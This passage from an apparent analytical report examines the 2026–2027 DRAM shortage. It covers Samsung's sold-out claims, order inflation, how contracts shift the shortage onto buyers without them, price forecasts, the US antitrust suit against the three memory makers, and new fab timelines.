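The November claim would be wrong if Samsung still had a substantial quantity of 2027 DRAM that it was willing to sell to a new customer. There is some evidence that it had such supply in October. KB's head of research said then that hyperscalers were competing for the uncommitted part, which suggests that Samsung had not yet allocated everything. 권 reported that Samsung said it didn't have much room for additional requests, which is weaker than saying it had none. Samsung could have allocated the rest in the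 following three weeks, but nobody has published figures that show this.

KB's 70% estimate would be wrong if the sources meant that signed multi-year contracts covered all of Samsung's conventional DRAM, which seems unlikely given Samsung's target. The estimate could also be too high, since it may just repeat the top of the target range. The November claim could still be true in that case, but it would depend more on loose promises. If only 50% were under long-term agreements, Samsung would have to promise 90% of the rest to reach 95%.

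KB's total of 80% includes HBM. If KB left out annual deals and informal allocations, Samsung had promised at least 80%, and the other 20% may not all have been free.

If the sources meant the whole industry, their account still conflicts with KB's, though less directly. Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so 30% of its conventional output would be roughly 11% of the industry's, and with that much open, the industry wouldn't be sold out either.

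### The share of demand that makers can meet

The reports' figure of 60–70% is a fulfilment rate:

fulfilment rate = quantity the makers can deliver / quantity customers ask for

A 65% fill rate means that customers who together ask for 100 gigabytes get 65. 财联社 attributes the figure to industry data recently cited in the media, and says the shortage may worsen in 2027. The figure's exact origin is hard to trace, but similar numbers had circulated since early 2026, when Samsung reportedly could fill only 70% of DRAM orders.

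An average like this hides large differences between products. According to The Korea Daily, SK hynix said in October that customers had requested more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, which means it could meet less than 50% of those requests.

The rate also depends on how much customers order, which may be more than they need. A server maker that needs 100 modules and expects to receive 80% of its order can ask for 125. It can also order 100 from Samsung and 100 from SK hynix, then cancel whichever order is slower. The industry calls this double ordering. Each memory maker sees orders from a real customer and can't easily tell that some are duplicates.

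Suppose customers need 100 units and the makers can deliver 80. The table shows how the fulfilment rate falls as customers inflate their orders.

| Orders above real need | Total orders | Measured fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 110 | 73% |
| 25% | 125 | 64% |
| 33% | 133 | 60% |

The true shortfall is 20% in every row, but with orders inflated by a quarter it looks like 36%. Inflated orders can also lead to further inflation. When every customer orders 125 units to get 100, the share of orders filled falls to 64%. Customers who then plan for 64% have to order 156 units, which lowers the share to 51%, although neither supply nor real need has changed.

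Delayed purchases have a similar effect. Samsung said in July that unmet demand from 2026 was carrying over into 2027 and adding to the pressure on supply, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics*. Suppose customers need 100 units in each year and receive 65 in the first. If they still want the missing 35, they ask for 135 in the second year. Even if supply grows by 23%, to 80, the fulfilment rate falls from 65% to 59%. Without the backlog it would have risen to 80%. The demand for the extra 35 units is real, but customers need them only once. Some of it will also disappear, since a phone maker that skipped a model in 2026 won't necessarily build it a year later.

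There is no direct evidence of how much double ordering took place in 2026. The new contracts should discourage it, because a customer that pays a deposit and has to take delivery loses money if it orders too much. Double ordering is also unlikely for HBM, because each maker's stacks have to pass tests with a particular accelerator. Inflated orders are more likely for standard DDR5 and LPDDR bought on short terms, which customers can cancel at little cost.

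Prices give some reason to think that real unmet demand is smaller than 30–40%. If makers can meet only 65% of firm demand, and buyers reduce their purchases by about 1% when the price rises by 10%, prices would have to rise about 74-fold to close the gap. Buyers would surely cut back faster than that at such prices, and price caps in many contracts limit increases. Still, TrendForce expected prices to rise only 10–15% in the fourth quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a third of firm demand going unmet.

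The spot market was weak too. TrendForce's average spot price for a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 0.49% to $43.54 on November 23, according to 财联社. That is still nearly three times the industry's average price per gigabyte, and DDR4 is an older product, so its price is weak evidence about server DDR5. But spot prices should have been rising if buyers without contracts were desperate for any DRAM they could get.

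The NAND market is a reason for caution about reports of sold-out supply. In August, DigiTimes expected the remaining 2027 NAND supply to be fully booked by the end of the month, according to TweakTown. Hüber reported that by November, TrendForce was forecasting that NAND prices could fall in the first quarter of 2027, because Chinese cloud companies were ordering fewer enterprise SSDs and output was growing. Either the bookings were less complete than DigiTimes expected, or customers reduced orders that had looked firm. The same could happen with DRAM, although more DRAM demand now comes with deposits.

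Samsung aims to put 60–70% of its total supply under multi-year contracts. This measure differs from the fulfilment rate, which falls if customers inflate their orders, while the contracted share of capacity stays the same. TrendForce compared this target with Micron's, which is about 50% of its long-term memory sales.

Together, the two figures suggest how uneven the shortage could be. Suppose Samsung can meet 65% of the demand it faces, has 65% of its output under contract and delivers everything it promised. The contracted customers then receive memory equal to about 42% of total demand. The remaining output equals 23% of total demand, but the other customers want 58%, so they get only about 39% of what they ask for. In practice, contracted customers also want more than their contracts provide, so the gap between the two groups would be somewhat smaller than in this example.

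### How the reports explained the shortage by HBM

Hüber attributes the shortage partly to growing demand for HBM, which needs considerably more wafer capacity than conventional DRAM. Faisal writes that producing advanced HBM uses large amounts of DRAM wafer capacity and leaves less for phones, laptops and servers. Neither gives a figure for how much more capacity HBM needs or how many wafers have moved to it. One Percent Lows and 财联社 attribute the shortage to AI demand for several kinds of memory, without making the argument about wafers.

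The explanation is correct but incomplete. The articles could have supported it with Micron's trade ratio of about three for HBM3E and TrendForce's forecast that HBM's share of wafers will rise from 22% to 30% during 2027. But they leave out that some capacity went back to DDR5 in mid-2026, when DDR5 was more profitable per wafer than HBM. Farooqui's August article describes HBM as the higher-margin product, which had stopped being true around the start of the year.

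TrendForce's wafer shares allow a rough estimate of HBM's part in the reported shortfall. Assuming makers can meet 65% of the demand for conventional DRAM while HBM takes 30% of wafers, they could meet about 72% if HBM had stayed at 22%, and about 93% if they used every HBM wafer for conventional DRAM. On paper, HBM therefore accounts for most of the gap, but the 93% figure isn't realistic. The cloud companies want much of their DDR5 for data centers that also need HBM, so without HBM they would have ordered less DDR5 too.

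The supply of conventional DRAM could still grow in 2027, even if makers shift toward HBM and sell all their output. 财联社 puts the upper limit for growth in DRAM bits at 20–25%, which would be fast for the industry. At that rate, if HBM's share of bits rises from 9% to 13%, as TrendForce forecasts, conventional output could grow by about 15–20%.

Samsung also forecast that it would ship 15–20% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (2026). Moving wafers to HBM reduces the number of bits produced, so new lines, denser chips and stock must have been adding more bits than the move to HBM was removing.

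Most of the increase must also come from conventional DRAM. If HBM makes up about 9% of Samsung's bits, as TrendForce estimates for the industry, even a 50% jump in HBM shipments would add less than five percentage points to the total. Conventional shipments would still have to grow by 12–17% in a single quarter.

The new level would matter for 2027 if Samsung could keep it up. If Samsung shipped the same amount in each of the first three quarters of 2026 and 15–20% more in the fourth, holding the fourth-quarter rate through 2027 would raise its annual shipments by 11–14%. That is about half of the growth that 财联社 gives as the upper limit. But if much of the increase comes from inventory, Samsung can't repeat it, and shipments could fall again in the first quarter of 2027.

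## What the sold-out supply meant for buyers of conventional memory

Many customers couldn't get as much conventional DRAM as they wanted, whether or not Samsung had sold all of its 2027 supply by November. How much a buyer suffered depended largely on its contracts. Cloud companies with five-year agreements were paying more but had their supply, while small firms were bidding for what was left.

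### Why buyers without contracts lose the most

As an illustration, suppose customers want 100 units of DRAM and the makers can deliver 65, the middle of the reported 60–70% fulfilment rate. Buyers with long contracts want 45 units and receive all of them. Everyone else wants 55 and gets the remaining 20, or 36%. In general,

share the others receive = (S − C) / (D − C)

where D is total demand, S is supply and C is the quantity under contract. In the example, 69% of supply is under contract, which is close to Samsung's target.

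The table keeps demand at 100 and contracts at 45 and varies the supply.

| Supply | Left for buyers without contracts | Share of the 55 they want |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 100% |
| 90 | 45 | 82% |
| 80 | 35 | 64% |
| 65 | 20 | 36% |

A 10% shortage across the whole market means an 18% shortage for buyers without contracts, and a 20% shortage means 36%. The real shortage at the end of 2026 was probably smaller than 35%, because some customers order more than they need, but even a mild shortage falls mainly on buyers without contracts.

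Each new long-term contract worsens the shortage for buyers without one. If buyers who want 10 of the 55 units sign long-term contracts, the makers have only 10 units left for customers who want 45, and the share of demand they can meet falls from 36% to 22%. Each contract therefore gives the remaining buyers more reason to sign, which may partly explain why Samsung was in talks with another ten customers by October.

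Buyers with long-term agreements can also compete for the supply those agreements don't cover. In early October, some Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM outside such agreements, and North American cloud companies quickly took that supply, according to TrendForce research reported in 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. The cancelled orders mostly helped the buyers that were already best protected.

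### Prices at the end of 2026 and forecasts for 2027

Contract prices were still rising in the fourth quarter, though much more slowly than at the start of the year. At an event in Seoul on November 18, TrendForce forecast a rise of 10–15% for general-purpose DRAM, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Samsung was reportedly raising its DRAM prices by around 20%, with the largest increases for HBM and server DRAM, according to TrendForce's December article *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026), which cited the Korean newspaper ETNews for the figure. The two numbers may both be right, because the first excludes HBM. Samsung's average DRAM price had also risen 20% in the third quarter, so if the fourth-quarter figure is right, it rose by about 44% in half a year.

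The next table shows TrendForce's November forecasts, with a price index that sets the third quarter of 2026 at 100.

| Quarter | Forecast change from previous quarter | Implied price level |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 110–115 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | 116–127 |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | 119–137 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 119–143 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 119–151 |

EconoTimes reports that Counterpoint expects smaller increases in early 2027 and stable prices from about mid-year. TrendForce's forecasts were far too low in late 2025, so prices could rise faster than the table shows.

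DRAM will still be expensive in 2027, even though prices will rise more slowly. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% that year, to $1.15 trillion, even after lowering its forecast in November. If makers ship 20–25% more bits, the upper limit that 财联社 reported, buyers will pay on average 35–41% more per bit than in 2026. Part of that increase comes from HBM, but much of it arises because conventional DRAM didn't reach its present price until late in 2026.

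Spot prices were falling slightly. On November 27 a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.71% from the previous reading, and an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71, down 0.95%, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). The DDR4 chip had lost about 2% in four days. Even so, the DDR5 chip, which holds 2 gigabytes, cost about $30 a gigabyte, twice the $15 average for all DRAM sold in the third quarter.

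### Cloud companies

The large North American cloud companies are the best protected, since most reportedly hold five-year contracts and can afford to buy more memory outside those contracts. The contracts guarantee quantities better than prices. Some include a price cap, but Samsung's reported price increases were steepest for the products these companies buy.

In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of capital spending by the world's major cloud companies in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expected these companies' total capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

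These figures imply that the money left for buildings, power equipment, processors and networks would fall by about 9% in 2027, even as total spending rose by half. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would take $93 of that in 2026 and $202 in 2027, leaving $105 and then $95 for everything else. Such a fall is hard to believe during a construction boom, and TrendForce has since cut its forecast for memory revenue, so the 68% share for 2027 is probably too high. But even a share near half would mean that cloud companies are getting far less computing equipment for each dollar than their spending totals suggest.

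### Phone and PC makers

Large phone and PC makers buy enough memory to negotiate directly with Samsung, but few are known to have had multi-year contracts by the autumn. Apple had been the only large technology company without a long DRAM contract with Samsung, 东方财富网 reported, and for years had insisted on short contracts and pushed the price down at each renewal. Short contracts help large buyers when memory gets cheaper every year, but when prices rise fivefold, they let the seller charge more at each renewal.

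On November 17, the Korean newspaper Maeil Business reported that Apple was close to a multi-year deal with Samsung for the DRAM in iPhones and MacBooks, according to EconoTimes' *Apple, Samsung Electronics Near Multiyear DRAM Supply Deal* (2026). The contract would run for four to five years from early 2027, with minimum volumes and market-based prices, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Nears Long-Term Samsung Memory Deal Amid Supply Shortage [Report]*. A day later, 신 (2026), in *애플도 '메모리 줄서기'···삼성·SK, 공급자 우위 굳힌다*, described the contract as signed. The earlier reports only call it close, and all of these reports seem to rely on unnamed industry sources, so the deal seems likely but is unconfirmed.

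AppleInsider's *Chip shortage forces Apple to sign long-term contract with Samsung* (2026) calls the terms unusually favourable to Samsung. If Levytam's description is right, Apple would be guaranteed a quantity of memory but not protected from further price rises, and it would have to buy the minimum volume even if iPhone sales were weaker than expected. Apple would benefit if prices fell, unless Samsung insisted on a price floor, as it has in other contracts.

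Apple's contract would matter to other buyers because of its size. If Apple sells about 240 million iPhones a year with an average of 10 gigabytes each, it needs about 19 billion gigabits of DRAM for phones alone, nearly 5% of what the industry ships in a year. Apple would have bought much of this memory anyway, so the contract wouldn't reduce total supply, but rivals could no longer outbid Apple for the part that Samsung supplies.

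Phone makers have passed on some of the cost. *Samsung may pull an Apple and make the Galaxy S26 series pricier* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Apple raised the prices of older iPhones when it launched the iPhone 18 Pro in September. Older models normally get cheaper at that point. The article also cites a Korean report that a phone carrier had told retailers to expect a wholesale increase of 149,600 won (about $110) on every Galaxy S26 model from October 1.

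Samsung did raise prices that day in the United States as well as South Korea, and blamed the memory shortage, according to Rao (2026) in *The Galaxy S26 price increase we were dreading is here*. The phones had been on sale since March. The table shows the US starting prices.

| Model | Before October 1 | From October 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S26 | $899.99 | $999.99 | 11% |
| Galaxy S26 Plus | $1,099.99 | $1,199.99 | 9% |
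| Galaxy S26 Ultra | $1,299.99 | $1,399.99 | 8% |

Versions with 512 gigabytes of storage also rose in price by $100, and the 1-terabyte Ultra by $200. The larger increase for the 1-terabyte model suggests that Samsung was recovering the cost of NAND as well as DRAM.

A rise of $100 is close to how much the cost of DRAM alone may have increased. By TrendForce's forecasts, 12 gigabytes of phone memory would have cost about $133 in the first quarter. If its price then rose in line with conventional DRAM prices, it would have reached about $240–255 in the third quarter, an increase of a little over $100. Phone memory may have risen less, since phone makers were bargaining hard by the summer. Samsung is also an unusual case because what its phone division pays for memory is income for its chip division.

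PC makers also face higher memory costs, but their products sell for less. At the third-quarter average of $15 a gigabyte, 16 gigabytes of memory cost about $240, compared with roughly $50 a year earlier. A company can absorb the extra $190 on a $2,000 laptop or pass it on to customers, but on a $500 laptop it would be more than the whole profit.

TrendForce expects demand for PCs and phones to weaken in 2027 as higher memory costs push up their prices. It also expects manufacturers to limit those increases by fitting less NAND storage in each device, 권 reported. They would cut storage even though TrendForce predicts falling NAND prices, because DRAM costs are still rising and a phone with too little DRAM runs badly from the first day. Weaker sales would free some DRAM, though cloud companies have so far quickly bought whatever other buyers gave up.

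### Car and network equipment makers

Car and network equipment companies, which had begun asking Samsung for long contracts by October, tend to use older memory and can't easily change it. A car maker may sell one electronic design for many years, and testing a replacement chip for heat, vibration and reliability can take a year or more. The three large memory makers announced in the second quarter of 2025 that they would wind down mainstream DDR4, which many of these designs use.

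The cost of memory matters less to a car maker than to a maker of cheap network equipment. At the November spot price of about $43 a gigabyte, 16 gigabytes of DDR4 for a car would cost about $680, or 1.7% of the price of a $40,000 vehicle. One gigabyte for a $100 home router would cost 43% of its selling price. Both companies would probably pay less under contract, but the router maker might have to redesign or drop the product. The car maker's greater risk is that a missing chip stops an assembly line, so it has good reason to pay for guaranteed supply.

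### Module makers and small firms

Module makers such as Adata and Team Group buy DRAM chips, mount them on circuit boards and sell them to shops and smaller PC builders. They were among the first to notice the effect of the contracts. In September, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) cited Team Group's general manager, Gerry Chen, on the supply module makers were receiving. Han wrote that the imbalance would get worse in 2027 as memory makers signed more long-term agreements.

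By late October the outlook had become much worse. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters. This forecast makes more sense if the sources were module makers or distributors describing the supply they expected to receive. It can't be right for total output, since Samsung expected its own shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

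In the earlier illustration, buyers without contracts receive 20 of the 65 units. If contracted deliveries rise from 45 units to between 51 and 55 while total output stays the same, those buyers are left with 10 to 14 units, a cut of 30–50%. They could lose supply even if total output rose, as long as contracted deliveries rose by more.

Module makers gain something from price rises because they profit from stock they bought earlier, as they did for much of 2026. But they need several times as much money to hold the same number of chips, and if spot prices keep falling, they lose money on the most expensive stock they have ever held.

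Small PC builders, electronics firms and repair shops pay spot prices or buy from someone who does. If TrendForce's forecast was right, the industry average price reached roughly $17 a gigabyte in the fourth quarter, while the spot price of DDR5 was $30. A small builder would then pay about $210 more than a large rival for the 16 gigabytes in each PC. The average covers many kinds of DRAM, so the actual difference could be larger or smaller, but it is probably more than a small builder's profit on a PC.

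The slight fall in spot prices gave these firms little relief. Prices may have fallen because buyers gave up, unable to sell products at the prices they would have to charge. TrendForce also reported that DRAM buying had slowed a little since early in the fourth quarter, as supply-chain companies reviewed their plans for 2027 and 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

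### Consumers

A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit for a desktop PC cost about $675 on average in the United States at the end of November, and the price was still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). Pritchard writes for a small technology site, so this average is less reliable than one from a price-tracking firm.

At that price, the kit costs less than the chips in it would on the spot market. A 32-gigabyte kit normally has sixteen 16-gigabit chips, which would cost about $965 at the November spot price. Module makers must therefore be using chips they bought earlier or at contract prices. As they replace that stock, shop prices could keep rising for some months even though spot prices have started to fall.

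People who don't build PCs pay for memory through the price of finished devices, as buyers of the Galaxy S26 did. Or they may pay the same price for a device with less memory, which is harder to notice.

### What buyers can do, and what it costs

The most effective step is to sign a longer contract, if Samsung will offer one. The main risk is buying too much at too high a price. In its base scenario, TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to fall in 2028. A five-year contract that starts in early 2027 would still have four years to run, and a price floor could keep the buyer from benefiting fully. The minimum quantity would also force a phone maker that sells 20% fewer phones than planned to store or resell the surplus memory, probably when other buyers have a surplus too.

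Prepaying may help a buyer get a contract, and it is cheap for a large company. If the deposit is about 4% of the contract's value, as Samsung's accounts suggest, and the buyer borrows it at 8%, the interest is about 0.3% of the contract's value a year. A small firm may be unable to borrow the money, and its orders are too small for Samsung to spend time negotiating. Small firms could buy together through a distributor, but each would then depend on the distributor to share the supply fairly.

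Buyers can also put less memory in each product. Cutting a laptop from 16 gigabytes to 12, or a phone from 12 to 8, saves about $60 at the third-quarter average price. The device then keeps fewer programs open, may feel slow sooner and has less room for an on-device AI model. The 4 gigabytes removed are about what a model with 4 billion parameters needs at one byte per parameter. Customers may also keep their old devices longer if the new ones don't have more memory.

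Buying an older type of DRAM no longer saves money on the spot market. DDR4 cost $42.71 a gigabyte in late November, 42% more than DDR5. DDR4 only makes sense for a company that already has a contract for it or stock of it, or whose product can't use anything newer. A company that redesigns a product for DDR4 would also depend on a type of memory that the largest makers are abandoning.

Buyers could also turn to Chinese suppliers. CXMT introduced its first LPDDR6 memory in 2026, and a Chinese flagship phone already uses it, 东方财富网 reported, so phone makers can switch without accepting an older product. But CXMT also said that demand for its DDR5 exceeded supply, so it has little reason to offer large discounts. New customers also have to test and approve the chips before using them. American companies face political risk too, because a law passed in 2022 is due to bar federal agencies from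 buying products with CXMT chips from December 2027. A PC maker that sells to the US government would have to make separate versions or avoid CXMT altogether.

### The antitrust suit against the makers

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in the Northern District of California on June 25, 2026. They accuse the companies of agreeing to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. On November 14, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*. *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (LitNews, 2026) gives the fullest account of the ruling.

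The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought DRAM indirectly, for example in a PC or from a shop. They rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and on the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin. The state laws matter because indirect buyers generally can't recover damages under the federal act. Both sides accept that the state claims succeed or fail with the federal one.

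According to the complaint, the three makers cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM and then announced the end of mainstream DDR4 within the same quarter of 2025. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026) quotes its allegation that they "decreased and locked up conventional DRAM supply" while prices soared. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that in a competitive market at least one maker would have expanded to take sales from the others. LitNews reports that the complaint alleges a 697% price increase over 18 months, but Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* gives roughly 700% over four years, so at least one of these periods is wrong.

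The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement, such as a message between executives. That makes the case difficult, because companies may legally watch each other and make the same decision, which courts call conscious parallelism. To get past a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs need "plus factors", additional facts that make a prior agreement plausible.

An earlier suit against the same three companies, over production limits in 2016 to 2018, was also dismissed. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that dismissal in 2022 because the plaintiffs had alleged parallel conduct without the required "something more" (Midpage, *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics*). In September 2026 the makers argued that the new suit recycled those claims (MLex, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims*, 2026), calling it a "repackaged version" of the old case (Law360,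 *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). They also said that booming AI demand was an obvious and lawful explanation for their conduct.

Judge Wise disagreed that the case was a rerun, but accepted only some of the plaintiffs' arguments.

| Allegation | How the judge treated it |
|---|---|
| Production cuts from late 2022 | Parallel conduct, even though Samsung followed about four and a half months later |
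| The move to HBM | Parallel, but not enough alone, since the complaint itself says HBM was more profitable when the move began |
| Long HBM contracts, refusal of long contracts for conventional DRAM, closure of Crucial and no expansion | Together, support an inference of agreement |
| Samsung and Micron delaying or halting new plants | Supports the inference |
| All three deciding to leave DDR4 in the same quarter | Supports the inference |
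| Near-identical questions to customers from January 2026 | Strongly support the inference |
| The end of DDR3 production | Set aside, because Micron kept making it |
| Public statements to investors | Didn't distinguish the case from the earlier one |
| Meetings at trade conferences | Not relied on |

According to TechSpot, a buyer reported that all three makers had begun, at almost the same time, to ask customers how they planned to use the DRAM they ordered. This seems to have impressed the judge most. The judge found AI demand a poor explanation for the timing because the AI boom had started years earlier.

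The makers may have a better explanation later. Prices were rising at a record pace in January 2026, which would give a seller its own reason to check whether customers were double ordering or planning to resell. That wouldn't explain why the questions were nearly identical. The similarity would be innocent if one maker copied a form it got from a customer, but it would be serious evidence against the companies if they exchanged drafts.

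Other parts of the complaint look weaker given what happened later in 2026. Samsung had refused a long contract even to its own phone division, which suggests it simply expected to sell at a higher price later. By the end of July, Samsung and SK hynix had agreed to long contracts with large customers. Both companies also reportedly moved spare capacity back to DDR5 when it became more profitable than HBM, as competitors would.

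On the other hand, makers kept up most of their HBM production when a wafer of DDR5 earned more. The plaintiffs could argue that this was against each company's interest unless it knew the others would do the same. The makers can answer that they had already promised that HBM to customers and expected better prices in 2027.

The ruling means only that the allegations, if true, make a conspiracy plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* stresses that the ruling isn't a finding that the makers are guilty. The judge hasn't awarded damages or decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other buyers. The ruling also doesn't require the companies to make more conventional DRAM or charge less for it.

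The case has drawn attention partly because of the companies' history. TechSpot says that all three pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002, but Tom's Hardware correctly names only Samsung and SK hynix, because Micron cooperated with investigators in return for leniency. The old convictions don't show that the companies conspired again.

The companies' answers to the complaint were due on December 7, and the judge set the first case management conference for January 12, 2027. If the case continues, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including any that explain the delayed plants and the customer questions. That will take time, so the suit is unlikely to affect what buyers pay for memory in 2027.

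## How long the shortage may last: new factories, Chinese makers and doubts about AI demand

Buyers without contracts will get relief when the makers produce more DRAM or when other customers want less of it. Forecasts for this range from late 2027 to the mid-2030s, and the latest dates come from people whose companies earn more while memory is scarce.

### Who expects what

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Interest |
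|---|---|---|---|
| Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group | March | Shortage until 2030 | SK Group controls SK hynix |
| Samsung | July, October | Worse in 2027, still tight in 2028 | Was negotiating long contracts |
| A former Samsung executive | Mid-year | Easing by late 2027 | None known |
| Adata's chairman | Mid-year | Shortage for a decade | Gains on its stock when prices rise |
| Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy | September | Much smaller gap in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 | Sells research |
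| Micron | September 30 | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | Was negotiating long contracts |
| Morgan Stanley | November 9 | Lower profitability from 2028 | Clients trade the shares |
| Goldman Sachs | November 22 | Severe shortage in 2027, near balance in 2028 | Clients trade the shares |
| TrendForce | November 27 | Contract prices falling from early 2028 | Sells research |

TweakTown's *Memory shortages will get only worse in 2027 and 2028, warns Samsung* reports that the former executive expected Chinese production to bring relief. It also quotes Samsung's Kim Jaejune, who thought it "unlikely to see any increase in incremental supply through 2028". Kim probably meant supply beyond what the makers had already planned, since Samsung itself expected to ship more bits within months.

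In October Samsung based its outlook for 2028 on the views of various research firms, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, so the outlook adds little to what those firms had published. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that he couldn't see when supply and demand would balance again. Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, points out that earlier industry forecasts had expected them to balance in 2028.

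The makers gain by predicting a long shortage, but outside analysts mostly agree with them about 2027. *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026) reports that Goldman thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years. In June the research firm IDC (2026) also expected the imbalance to outlast 2027 in key segments, but warned that the conditions behind it wouldn't last indefinitely.

The main disagreement is about 2028. Goldman expects DRAM supply to fall 5.1% short of demand in 2027 but only 1.2% short in 2028, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. It forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028, compared with the 5% fall it previously expected for 2028. The 2027 shortfall is far smaller than the 30–40% implied by the reported fulfilment rate, which is another sign that inflated orders make the shortage look worse than it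 is.

In a March report for Counterpoint, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Hwang (2026) also picked 2028 as the likely turning point because new plants would then be raising their output. In TrendForce's main scenario, conventional DRAM contract prices first fall in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In TrendForce's weaker scenario, server purchases slow sharply, buyers run down their stocks and prices start falling one quarter earlier.

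These forecasts look more than a year ahead, and DRAM prices can reverse within a year. On December 30, 2024, TrendForce predicted that DRAM prices excluding HBM would fall 8–13% in the next quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*. Prices fell that quarter, but by the end of 2025 they were rising sharply. 2028 is therefore at best the most likely year for the market to turn.

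### From clean room to volume output

A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start operating, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The table gives rough times for each step, though these vary between sites and builders overlap some steps.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Prepare the site and put up the building | 12–18 months |
| Fit out the clean room with filtered air, pure water, gases and power | 6–9 months |
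| Install and adjust the first machines | 6–12 months |
| Process the first wafers | 3–4 months |
| Raise the yield and pass customers' tests | 3–9 months |
| Fill the rest of the building with machines | 1–2 years or more |

A maker with an empty clean room can skip the first two steps, which is why space became so valuable in 2026.

A finished plant adds little supply at first. Mehrotra told investors that output from a new fab becomes meaningful only a few quarters after the first wafers. A hypothetical plant might build up to 100,000 wafers a month in equal monthly steps over two years, and need four months to turn a wafer into a product it can sell. If it started in January, it would sell the output of only 150,000 wafers by December, compared with 1.2 million in a full year at capacity. The industry processes roughly 1.8 million wafers a month, so the plant would add about 0.7% to supply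 in its first year and 5.6% at full capacity.

The large memory makers can afford to build more factories. Samsung plans to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, including 76.8 trillion in its chip division, 권 reported. The division's operating profit in the third quarter alone was 106.5 trillion won. TechInsights expects the three large makers together to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, enough to pay for 15 to 20 fabs at the price per fab CSIS gives. But the makers remember earlier gluts, and IDC thinks they are deliberately restraining supply.

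### The plants on the way

| Plant | Expected date | What it will make |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek | New line at volume by early 2027 | DRAM, largely for HBM4 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | 2028 | DRAM, including HBM |
| Samsung Onyang | June 2028 | HBM4E and later HBM |
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Adding output since its completion | Mainly HBM |
| SK hynix Yongin, first fab | First clean room in 2027 | DRAM, including HBM |
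| SK hynix Yongin Y2 and Cheongju M17 | Later; all four Yongin fabs by 2033 | Memory |
| Micron Boise, first fab | Output from 2027 | DRAM |
| Micron Boise, second fab | Late 2028 | DRAM |
| Micron New York | About 2030 | DRAM |

Samsung announced the date for P5 in November 2025. Micron gave investors the dates for its second Boise fab and for New York that December. Any of these dates may have changed since.

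SK hynix has brought the completion of its Yongin site forward from 2045 to 2033, 张 reports. It is investing 35.2 trillion won in its Y2 plant and 19.1 trillion in its M17 plant. Yongin could add to DRAM supply from 2028, Wang (2026) reports in the DigiTimes article *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. In *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, CSIS says SK hynix's new plants in Korea and the United States are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. Micron spent more than $25 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and its spending on buildings alone will rise by over $10 billion the following year.

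Samsung's investment figure is a poor guide to future DRAM supply because it also covers NAND and the foundry business, which is equipping a plant in Taylor, Texas. Samsung also reportedly plans to convert its second plant in Xi'an to newer NAND.

On November 13, One Percent Lows reported that Samsung was investing 46 trillion won in an HBM packaging plant. This is probably the Onyang project, which Samsung has started about a year early. It costs more than Y2, but it stacks and tests dies made at another factory, so by itself it adds no DRAM wafers or conventional memory.

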